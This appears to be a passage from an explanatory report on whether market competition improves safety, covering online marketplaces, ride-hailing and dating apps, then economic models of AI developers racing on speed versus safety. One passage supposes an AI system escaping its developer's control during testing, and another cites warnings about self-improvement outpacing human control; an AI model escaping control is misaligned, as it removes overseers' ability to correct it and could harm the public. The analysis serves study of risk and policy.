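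Refunds give a marketplace more reason to screen sellers if it pays for them itself. If each dishonest seller also costs it $1,000 in refunds, the check is worth $130. Ratings make screening cheaper, because buyers report who cheated them and the marketplace can remove those sellers after a few sales. But ratings only help with faults buyers notice, and only if the reviews are genuine.

### Bought reviews on Amazon

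Many reviews are fake. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers pay people to buy a product and give it five stars. Research assistants visited randomly chosen groups every week from October 2019 to June 2020 and sampled about 1,500 products. For comparison, the researchers tracked products that appeared beside these in Amazon's search results, according to *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which uses the same data.

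Amazon eventually deleted roughly half of the reviews on products whose sellers had bought reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. Suppose a seller spends $1,000 on reviews and earns an extra $30 a day while they stay up. After 100 days, the seller has earned an extra $3,000. Amazon would have to delete the reviews within 33 days to make buying them unprofitable.

When sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor. He and colleagues also used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to estimate that manipulating ratings has a large causal effect on sales. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. A little-known seller has few other ways to stand out among dozens of similar phone cases, so competition between sellers probably encourages them to buy reviews.

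A study of Amazon alone can't show whether competition between marketplaces would discourage fake reviews. Amazon earns commission on the extra sales they generate but risks losing buyers' trust in its ratings. A stronger rival would make that risk more serious only if buyers could tell that the rival's reviews were more reliable. Facebook, where the sellers find their reviewers, loses almost nothing when those reviews lead someone to buy a bad product on Amazon.

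### Unsafe goods on Temu and Shein

Buyers can't rate hazards they can't see, such as poor insulation in a charger or a toxic chemical in a toy. The Chinese marketplaces Temu and Shein grew quickly in Europe by offering a huge range of very cheap goods, and regulators there have accused both of letting sellers offer illegal products.

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In May 2026 the European Commission fined Temu €200 million under the act for failing to properly assess the risks from unsafe products sold on its platform. An independent organisation had bought goods from Temu and tested them for the Commission. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching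 the Digital Services Act*). Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it concerned a 2024 assessment that did not reflect its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

The Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the breach in October. In November it issued a second, preliminary finding about the controls themselves. Temu requires test reports for only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the ones it receives, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). Temu has classified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not give them priority for physical checks. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Temu up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

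Shein had six significant cases pending in August 2026, four of them in Europe (Executive Digest's *Shein arrisca multas de milhares de milhões na Europa*, 2026). In *Shein afronta multas potenciales de hasta 3.800 millones solo por sus litigios*, García Ropero (2026) put the possible European fines at up to €3.8 billion. The largest fine would come from the European Commission's investigation into illegal products, which has not yet established a breach.

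Price competition could explain the missing test reports. If testing a toy costs $1,000 and the seller expects to sell 2,000 of them, the test adds 50 cents to the cost of each. That hardly matters for a $30 toy, but a seller of $3 toys may leave for a marketplace that doesn't require a report. A marketplace that required them would lose much of the variety of cheap toys that attracts its buyers.

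But older marketplaces had much the same problem before Temu arrived. In 2020 European consumer groups tested 250 products from Amazon, eBay, AliExpress and Wish, and 66% failed. In 2025 the German product tester Stiftung Warentest and its partners tested 162 products from Temu and Shein, and 110 (68%) did not meet European standards. The groups tested different products and chose types they thought likely to be unsafe, so these figures don't show how common unsafe goods are on any site. But they make it unlikely that new competition from Temu and Shein created the problem. A simpler explanation is that all these marketplaces let distant sellers offer goods whose dangers buyers can't see, and the marketplaces seldom pay for the harm.

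Like Google's identity check for app developers, a legal minimum can keep marketplaces from using looser checks to attract sellers. In the United States, the INFORM Act requires all online marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume sellers. Temu paid $2 million in the first case under the law, according to PPC Land. But verifying sellers' identities doesn't ensure that their products, such as chargers, are safe.

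### Refund-only rules in China

Chinese marketplaces have competed hard on refunds, a protection that buyers notice immediately. In 2021 Pinduoduo, whose parent company also owns Temu, began letting some dissatisfied buyers get a refund without returning the goods. Its larger rivals Taobao and JD.com adopted similar "refund-only" rules in late 2023, when Pinduoduo was taking business from them. This sequence suggests that competition spread the policy, though no study has isolated the effect of competition.

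The marketplaces could offer generous refunds because the sellers paid for them. A seller who buys an item for $8 and sells it for $10 needs four more sales to recover the $8 if one buyer keeps the item and gets a refund. Dishonest sellers lost money under these rules, but so did honest ones whose customers made false complaints. A marketplace that doesn't pay for refunds has little reason to investigate whether a seller is honest.

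Sellers complained that they could not refuse, because leaving a large marketplace meant losing most of their customers. Taobao loosened its rule in 2024 for shops with high ratings. In April 2025, under pressure from regulators, the main marketplaces agreed to stop imposing refunds on sellers once buyers had received the goods. Competition had increased protection for buyers but had given the marketplaces no reason to consider the cost to honest sellers.

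### Uber and Lyft

Ride-hailing companies also need enough drivers and passengers. Passengers want a car within minutes, so a company that rejects many drivers risks losing passengers to its rival. Both groups can switch easily, and *Competition and Collusion in Two-Sided Markets with an Outside Option* (2025) describes multi-homing (using more than one platform) in this market as "pronounced". If passengers could compare safety, the ease of switching would put strong pressure on Uber and its smaller American rival, Lyft, to improve it.

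Riders can't easily compare safety. Uber had published 12,522 reports of serious sexual assault in the United States from 2017 to 2022. Steel's investigation for the New York Times, *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (2025), revealed sealed court records showing that the company had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct in those years. Uber replied that about three-quarters of these concerned less serious behaviour, such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance, and that it had not audited the reports, some of which could be false claims for refunds. Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, wrote in *Uber's record on safety is clear* (2025) that the reports came from 0.006% of 6.3 billion trips and that the rate of serious assaults fell by 44% over the period.

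Uber's internal documents describe several measures that it tested, delayed or decided not to require:

| Measure | What Uber learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Matching passengers and drivers by predicted risk | A 2018 test in Los Angeles anticipated 15% of sexual assaults | Used it across the country by 2022, but still sent drivers on trips it rated high-risk |
| Cameras that record by default | A 2017 presentation found them feasible and likely to reduce misconduct | Left video recording to drivers' choice |
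| Matching women with women | Made rides much safer for both | Offered it in Saudi Arabia in 2019, but did not announce an American trial until July 2025 |

Nilles says the matching system reduced reports of assault and misconduct by 10%, and that refusing all risky trips would leave people stranded outside bars at night. Uber's option to request a woman driver became available nationwide in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Uber Expands Female Driver Option in US Amid Assault Complaints*, 2026).

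Competition with Lyft explains little of this. Uber feared that requiring cameras would make its drivers look like employees, who would be entitled to a minimum wage and overtime. A monopolist would want to avoid those costs too, though a company with a close rival has more to lose by being the only one to pay them. Uber also worried that women-only matching would provoke political reactions and discrimination lawsuits that it estimated could cost over $100 million.

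Uber left the times and days when assaults were most common out of its safety reports, and an internal presentation warned that publishing them could mean fewer users at peak times. Uber says it didn't want to push people into driving drunk or walking home. If only one company publishes such figures, it may lose passengers to a rival that is no safer, so competition can discourage disclosure unless both have to publish.

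### Checks on drivers' pasts

Uber paid $7.15 for a background check covering seven years, when a lifetime check cost $13.80, according to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter summarising the New York Times. In 22 states, Uber accepted drivers with violent convictions at least seven years old. Lyft rejected anyone with a violent felony conviction, however old (Engadget's *Uber allows violent felons to drive on its platform, investigation finds*).

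The longer check would cost an extra $6.65 million for a million drivers, but losing drivers could cost much more. When Massachusetts reviewed ride-hailing drivers in 2017, it banned more than 8,000 the companies had approved, or about 11%. Lyft still kept the stricter rule on violent felonies even though it had fewer drivers to spare, so competition did not force both companies down to the same standard.

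Uber kept its looser rule for years despite Lyft's example. It did not announce a lifetime ban on drivers with convictions for violent felonies, sexual crimes or stalking until June 2026, after the newspaper had exposed its policy (CNN's *Uber announces stricter background checks for drivers*, 2026). It was also facing more than 3,000 sexual assault lawsuits. Publicity and the lawsuits explain the change better than passengers moving to Lyft, because few passengers knew that the rules differed.

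These differences in policy don't show that Lyft's rides were safer. Lyft recorded more than 4,000 sexual assaults from 2017 to 2019, while Uber recorded over 3,000 in 2018 alone (Fortune, 2021), but Uber carried many more passengers. Each company's own reports also depend on how it classifies complaints, and the United States has no central database of these incidents.

Having two companies also weakens screening, because a driver banned by one can apply to the other. Lyft barred a driver after a passenger accused him of rape in 2019, and by the next year he was driving for Uber. In March 2021 the companies began sharing the names of drivers they had barred for serious assaults. They had spent over a year resolving antitrust and privacy concerns, according to Fortune (2021). Two months after the sharing began, the driver Lyft had barred assaulted an Uber passenger, and a jury convicted him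 of sexual battery. Uber said it had received no notice about him from Lyft, which declined to comment (Steel, *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road*).

### Banned members on Match Group's apps

A company that owns several dating apps should find it easier to keep a banned person off all of them. Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish and other dating apps, so it can share bans among them without negotiating with a competitor. In February 2025 the Dating Apps Reporting Project, a joint investigation by The Markup, the Guardian and other outlets, reported that bans often failed to keep people out. The Markup's reporters created accounts, got Tinder to ban the accounts over reports of sexual assault, and then tried to return. They could rejoin Tinder with the same name, birthday and photographs, and open accounts on other Match apps without changing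 their details.

Match had kept a central record of users accused of assault since 2019, so it had the means to share information. The company said it took every report seriously and removed and blocked accounts that broke its rules. The Markup's tests show that particular accounts could return, but they don't measure how many dangerous people did.

Match may also have had less incentive to enforce bans well because, as with Instagram and Facebook, some people who leave Tinder over safety will move to Hinge, which Match also owns. But the investigation did not run the same tests on Bumble, Match's main independent rival, so it can't show whether a separate owner would have enforced bans better.

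Other features of dating apps would affect safety whoever owned them. Members don't see ratings or past complaints about each other, so they can't avoid someone others have reported. Strict identity checks would make it harder to return under a false name, but they would also put off some honest people, and a dating app with fewer members is less useful to everyone. Both Match and a smaller rival would therefore have reason to hesitate before requiring strict checks.

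### A merger of pet-sitting services

None of these cases shows what would have happened with more or less competition. A merger of two American pet-sitting marketplaces allows a better test. In March 2017 Rover, the largest, bought its closest competitor, DogVacay, and closed it within four months. People need a sitter near home, so each area is a separate market. The merger removed an important competitor in some areas but changed competition little where Rover already dominated.

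Farronato, Fong and Fradkin (2022), in *Dog Eat Dog*, used this variation. They matched areas where Rover had been less dominant with areas where it had more than 80% of the market and a similar number of sitters were active. They then calculated

effect = (change in contested areas) − (change in areas Rover already dominated)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national rise in pet ownership, cancels out. The data cover both services before and after the merger, including requests, bookings, how often requests led to a booking, ratings, and whether users left. Existing Rover users made more requests, but many DogVacay users left, and the market as a whole was not substantially better off. *To Combine or Not?* (2026), which tracks consumers' spending after the food-delivery service Postmates merged with a rival, also finds limited gains.

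Neither result measures safety. Ratings come closest, but a five-star average can hide a rare serious accident. A study of safety could apply the same formula to injuries, complaints and the time taken to suspend a sitter, all per thousand bookings. It would also have to follow people who left the platform, because some DogVacay customers arranged later stays privately with the same sitter, and the company's records would miss any accidents there.

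The design can also detect only changes that differ from place to place, a limitation that matters more for safety than for bookings. It could show, for example, whether Rover became more reluctant to suspend popular sitters in areas where customers no longer had an alternative. But if Rover had responded to the loss of its main competitor by weakening its background checks everywhere, safety would have fallen equally in both groups of areas, and the formula would have shown no effect. To study a national policy, researchers would need to compare Rover with similar companies that did not merge.

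## Models of safety spending by competing AI developers

Researchers can't study AI developers by comparing areas, as they could with pet-sitting services, because there are only a few frontier developers and each sells much the same products everywhere. Economists have therefore relied mainly on mathematical models in which firms race to build a very powerful AI system. They can use these models to find which assumptions make competition dangerous, and then ask whether those assumptions are realistic, but not to predict how much a real company will spend on safety.

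### A simple race

A small invented example illustrates the basic conflict. Each of *n* firms has one unit of resources, and spends *x* on speed and 1 − *x* on safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. If the winner spent *x* on speed, a disaster follows with probability *x* and destroys the prize. When a firm's rivals have a combined speed of *S*, it can expect to collect

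[*x* / (*x* + *S*)] × (1 − *x*)

of the prize. Going faster raises the first factor and lowers the second. The firm does best when the two effects cancel out, which happens where

1/*x* − 1/(*x* + *S*) = 1/(1 − *x*)

If all the firms are alike, *S* is (*n* − 1) × *x*, and the equation becomes

*x* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1)

With two firms, each spends 33% of its resources on speed. The share rises to 40% with three firms and 44% with five, but never goes above 50%, however many firms enter. A single firm wins at any speed, so it spends almost nothing on speed.

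The first rival causes most of the reduction in safety spending. A firm's potential gain from speeding up depends on the share of the race it does not already hold. That share rises from zero to a half when the first rival enters, but only from a half to two-thirds when the second does.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that waiting costs a single firm nothing, customers don't care about safety, and a disaster costs the losers nothing. If a disaster instead costs every firm as much as the prize is worth, whoever causes it, then *x* = (*n* − 1) / (3*n* − 1), which is 20% for two firms, 25% for three and 29% for five. The firms are more careful, but the race may no longer be worth running. With two firms, each expects to gain 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2 of a prize. With three, each expects to gain nothing, and with five, each expects to lose 0.14.

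Even so, none of the five firms would gain by quitting. The other four would continue, with a 27% chance of disaster, so a firm that quit would have an expected loss of 0.27 times the value of the prize and no chance of winning.

### The critical number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a theoretical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

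When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. As in the simple race, a firm with rivals can gain by winning in their place, and because it is less likely to win, it has less to protect by being careful.

They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, though the firms race anyway. In the simple race with shared losses, the critical number is three. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms still race because a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why the head of an AI company might sincerely warn about the technology while investing billions in it, and might want rules that bind everyone.

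*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) concludes that such a race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much liability that would take. But a court can't collect damages from a company that the catastrophe has destroyed, so developers would have to pay in advance, for example through compulsory insurance.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but they make it safer only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they make it more dangerous. The likely explanation is that a firm's speed also brings AGI forward for everyone. If AGI is worth having, this is a benefit, but it matters less once well-funded firms are all moving quickly, so they put more into safety. If AGI has a negative expected value, the harm of bringing it forward holds each firm back. This restraint weakens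 when everyone is moving quickly, because one firm slowing down hardly delays AGI, so the firms put more into speed.

A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms by leaving them less to spend on safety, but it should reduce the risk in a crowded market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help. The project adds a competitor, but it gives private firms less reason to hurry because losing to a careful project is less dangerous than losing to a reckless one. This depends on the project staying cautious when it falls behind.

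### Are two rivals worse than five?

Economists disagree about how adding more firms affects safety once there are at least two. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early model, found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. But *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two rivals are the worst case and that further rivals make everyone more careful. Polborn also co-wrote the AGI model with two other economists, so the disagreement comes from the two models' assumptions.

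In Polborn's model, each player decides how few restrictions to place on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player goes beyond some unknown limit, the result is a catastrophe that harms every player equally, including those who would have lost the contest. A reckless player therefore faces the same danger however many rivals it has, but it gains less from a small improvement when it has to beat four rivals instead of one.

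In the simple race model, a firm's recklessness matters only if the firm wins. Having more competitors reduces both the gain and the danger from recklessness, so the firm doesn't become more careful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a third model with illustrative numbers. Each developer chooses how much computing power to devote to making its AI more capable during the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The table compares the three models. The Polborn column uses the paper's formula, assuming that the value of winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and that a 10% stronger technology multiplies a player's odds against a rival by 17.

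| Number of developers | Chance of disaster in the simple race | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe in Polborn's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near 0 | 6% | Near 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 40% | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 43% | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 44% | 81% | 32% |

The figures in Polborn's column are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every player is as reckless as possible, because a player gains nothing from caution if a rival will cause the catastrophe anyway.

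Gan's figure for three developers is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies developing at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then chose the strength of competition so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The other rows follow from those choices, so the figures are useful for comparing market structures but don't predict the risk from real companies.

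Which model is more realistic depends partly on where the danger comes from. An AI system that escaped its developer's control during testing could do great harm even if the company never led the market, which supports Polborn's assumption that a losing firm can cause the catastrophe. But in Polborn's model, five equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one, because they all face the same unknown limit. If each developer could cause an accident independently, the total risk would grow with the number of developers. Two developers with a 15% chance each of causing a catastrophe would create a total risk of about 28%, while five more careful developers with a 10% chance each would create a total risk of about 41%.

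Gan runs a similar test, keeping the danger from each developer's work fixed as others join. Developers may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case up to five developers.

In all three models, adding a second developer increases the risk more than adding any later one. Their results differ on whether a merger that reduced five developers to four would lower the risk at all.

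### When two firms can hold back

Two firms that can observe each other may be able to agree to slow down without a contract. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. If the more capable firm advances beyond what safety knowledge covers, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

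Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. When both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% when both pace. If the risk of disaster from racing is constant, there are three possibilities:

| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
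| Under 5% | Race, because the extra 5 points of growth are worth more than the risk |
| 5% to 10% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Over 10% | Can pace, and will not both race whatever happens |

In the middle range of risk, both firms would be better off if both slowed down. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and gets only a brief period of safety. When the risk is above 10%, a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did. It would give up 10 points of growth a year, half of the 20% it could have had from its own development, but avoid a larger risk.

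A low yearly risk is therefore not reassuring. Firms facing a 4% yearly risk would race, and the chance of a disaster within 20 years would be about 55%.

Pacing also depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other cheats. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. In the same example, if firms discount future profits by 30% a year, pacing can last with a delay of up to three and a half years when the yearly risk is 8%, but only up to about ten and a half months when the risk is 6%. Rules requiring companies to disclose the capabilities of their internal models could therefore help them restrain one another.

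This result may not hold in markets with more than two firms. The model also leaves out safety spending, since it assumes that safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

### One company's promise

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm may also slow its rivals by committing itself to caution. In the simple race with two firms, each spends 33% on speed and expects to collect 0.333 of the prize. If one can bind itself to 30%, the other does best by cutting its own spending on speed to 32%. The first firm's expected prize then rises to 0.336, while the second firm, which made no commitment, gains more, with its expected prize rising to 0.351.

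If a firm makes a deeper commitment and promises to spend only 20% on speed, its rival cuts its own share to 29%, but the firm's expected prize falls to 0.327. We should therefore expect companies to volunteer for modest restraint but not for large cuts in speed.

Gan's figures suggest that even a large cutback by one developer would lower the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule. If one of three developers almost stopped its capability research, the other two would cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. A rule imposing the same restraint on all three would reduce that chance to 6% and lengthen development from 18 months to 69.

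In Gan's model, publishing every research finding immediately could work as well as such a rule, because no developer could then get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publication could also help people who want to misuse the technology, a risk the model leaves out.

### Falling behind in an experiment

The models assume that firms calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in a race. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but it added to a risk that the player alone faced. That risk could rise to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending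 on the version of the game.

Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they fell behind, and less likely when they were ahead. Their first choice predicted their later ones. These patterns explained unsafe behaviour better than people's general attitudes to risk did.

The link between falling behind and choosing unsafe development emerged in exploratory analyses, and it is weaker evidence than a causal estimate because the researchers did not assign players to fall behind. But differences between cautious and reckless players are unlikely to explain it. Habitually cautious players would progress more slowly and tend to fall behind, which would make the players who were behind look more cautious. The wish to catch up is harder to separate from retaliation, because a player usually falls behind after an opponent has made unsafe choices.

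The players' behaviour in the experiment resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the follower races and the leader waits. In their model, this can end with both firms pacing. In the experiment, an early unsafe choice could lead both players to make a series of unsafe choices.

The experiment did not vary the structure of the race, so it can't show whether more competitors would have led to more unsafe development. The risk from unsafe development also fell only on the player who chose it, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone. People playing for small sums may behave differently from a company whose staff, board and investors influence its decisions.

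### When rivalry increases safety spending

Firms in a race take business from each other by going faster, and can also do so by being safer if unsafe products cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. In the model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing companies, and both the developer and those companies can pay for safety training.

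A company's cost per sale in Tsoy's model is

*a* + *b* / *N*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *N* is the amount of safety training data, *b* is how much accidents cost the company in fines and lost reputation, and *β* is how quickly training reduces them. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of its extra customers come from rivals. The company counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are not one. Competing companies therefore invest more in safety than they would if they worked together to maximise their total profit.

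Suppose four companies sell products with a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* is 1. Under these formulas, each uses 73% more safety data than it would if the four coordinated. But more competition does not always mean more safety. Going from two such companies to four reduces each one's safety data by about 15%, because each sells less and so gains less from lower costs. As with browser patches, a fixed safety effort is less worthwhile when more firms split the market.

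The developer may spend too little on safety because the work benefits all its customers, but its fees recover only part of that value. For example, if it can bargain for half the value through a subscription fee, and quadrupling its safety data only doubles the benefit to customers, it will collect a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry.

This makes the final products less safe only if the companies rely entirely on the developer for safety training. If they also do their own, they make up the difference, at greater expense.

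In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum safety standard for the final products makes them safer only if it exceeds what companies already do. A low standard for the developer's AI model just moves work from the companies to the developer. The products become safer only once that standard exceeds what the companies would have achieved themselves. If either standard is too strict, the companies may stop using the AI model or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce the standards perfectly.

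Competition has this benefit only for accidents that cost the companies money, which leaves out most harm to outsiders unless regulators fine the companies for it.

### Waiting for a rival to test the product

Competition can also make companies release products too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing a system shows whether it is safe, and because the two systems are similar, each firm learns something from the other's release.

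If releasing first brings a large enough advantage, both firms may release too early. This is more likely when their technology is similar, because a firm whose own system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and would then lose customers by releasing second. But if private tests are unreliable and the systems are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. The two firms can then learn less from real use than would maximize their joint profits. These results apply only to harms that firms can stop by withdrawing the product, as the model assumes.

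Choi and colleagues also calculate how much of the harm a firm should pay for if it has no competitors. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of the firm's profit, the firm receives a quarter of the benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would wait too long to release. With a competitor, even the right amount of liability may not prevent an early release, because releasing first is still an advantage.

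### Adding customers who care about safety

Two changes to the simple race show how much customers matter. First, suppose that a prize won sooner is worth more, so the firm's payoff is also proportional to its speed, *x*. A single firm now has a reason to hurry and spends half its resources on speed. Second, suppose that customers reward safety, so that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to

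*x* × (1 − *x*)<sup>*k*</sup>

where *k* measures how much customers care about safety relative to speed. If *c* stands for (*n* − 1) / *n*, each firm spends

*x* = (1 + *c*) / (2 + *c* + *c* × *k*)

on speed. The table gives the results.

| Number of firms | Customers ignore safety (*k* = 0) | Care equally about both (*k* = 1) | Care more about safety (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
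| 2 | 60% | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 63% | 50% | 36% |
| 5 | 64% | 50% | 35% |

Competition lowers safety spending in the first column, makes no difference in the second and raises it in the third. The first rival still has the largest effect, but that effect can now be good or bad.

The value of *k* probably differs between kinds of harm. A bank that buys an AI model cares whether it leaks customers' data or gives wrong answers, and can test for both. The bank has much less reason to favor a model that refuses to help a stranger design a weapon. Competition could therefore make AI models more reliable while weakening controls on misuse, much as hospitals in the earlier example improved their rooms and neglected data security.

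Safety work that makes a product better also reduces the conflict between safety and speed. Training that teaches a model to follow instructions accurately, for example, may prevent accidents and attract customers. If every dollar spent on safety in the original race also added as much speed as 20 cents spent directly on speed, the share that each firm spends directly on speed would fall from 33% to 17% with two firms, and from 44% to 31% with five. But competition gives companies a reason to choose safety work that improves the product over work that only protects outsiders.

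Better safety can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, when three developers are required to raise their safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

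The case for consolidation is strongest if the main danger is a catastrophe, being first is worth a great deal, and customers don't reward safety. A single developer would have no rival to beat and would suffer more from a catastrophe than any one of several competitors would. It could also spread the fixed cost of safety research over more customers, as Meta could after it bought Instagram.

But most of this benefit comes from removing the last rival. In the original simple race, going from five firms to four reduces the chance of disaster only from 44% to 43%. The same change makes no difference in Gan's model, because both four and five developers already race as fast as they can, and in Polborn's it increases the risk. A government that allowed one merger after another could weaken competition for customers for years before it got much protection against catastrophe.

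A single developer might not be as patient as the simple race suggests. Its investors may want their money soon, and it may fear a foreign rival or a new entrant. Once it loses by waiting, even a monopolist in the example spends half its resources on speed. It would also have less reason to fix ordinary errors, since customers would have no competitor to switch to.

The models mostly leave out the harm that a single winner could do without an accident, such as charging high prices, refusing customers it disliked or using its power over other companies and governments. If thousands of hospitals and banks relied on the same AI system, one fault could disrupt them all at once. Suppose that replacing five developers with one reduced the chance of disaster from 44% to almost nothing, but gave the winner a chance of abusing its power in an equally harmful way. Consolidation would be worthwhile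 only if that chance, which none of these models estimates, was below 44%.

Weakening the advantage of a head start could reduce the risk without reducing the number of developers. In Gan's model, removing one of three developers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while keeping all three but halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning lowers it to 49%. A head start would matter less if customers could easily switch to a better AI system released later, because arriving first would no longer secure their business. Easy switching might therefore make a race safer, even though extra competitors make it more dangerous.

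The value of an early lead in AGI is uncertain. RAND, an American research organisation, contrasts two views. On one, rivals would imitate the leader and gradually catch up, as they have with earlier technologies. On the other, AGI may differ enough from those technologies for the leader to stay ahead permanently. Companies that believe the second view have a much stronger reason to race, even if it is wrong.

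## How AI developers' spending and release decisions respond to rivals

So far, no AI developer has held a long lead. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reprinted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company with a three-month lead that holds back a model for six weeks gives up almost half of that lead. Developers therefore have good reason to consider their rivals when deciding how careful to be, and some have said publicly that they do.

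### A concentrated market with a changing leader

Three companies sell most of the AI models that businesses buy. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an analysis by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which found that Anthropic had 40% of the business market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These three shares alone give a Herfindahl index of 2,770, higher than that of a market with four equal firms. But Anthropic and Google had taken business from OpenAI, the former leader, over the previous two years, so customers evidently can move between the established developers.

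Some buyers see little difference between competing AI models. Sasan Goodarzi, the chief executive of the accounting-software company Intuit, called them "commodities". If most buyers agree, a developer that charges more to pay for safety work will lose business unless customers can see what they are paying for.

High fixed costs limit how many developers can survive. A developer pays for research and training before it sells anything, and serving one more customer then costs comparatively little. If *R* is the whole market's yearly revenue, *m* is the margin and *F* is what each developer must spend per year to stay at the frontier, then

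number of developers the market can support ≤ *m* × *R* / *F*

A hypothetical market with $60 billion in revenue and an 80% margin leaves $48 billion to cover fixed costs, enough for four developers with fixed costs of $10 billion each. If a price war halves the margin, the market can support only two. A legal requirement that added $3 billion to each developer's fixed costs would reduce the number from four to three, so strict safety rules can increase concentration.

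The real sums are much larger. In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Some of that computing power will presumably run models for customers instead of training new ones, so the $800 billion isn't all a fixed cost.

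Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a message to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that this process could advance faster than people can control it.

### What developers disclose about safety spending

Outsiders can't tell whether competition has changed developers' safety budgets because they have few figures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. That fraction could be 10% or 40%, and it includes public communication as well as research.

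In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Because the amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company grew, falling to 2% if the supply increased tenfold. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

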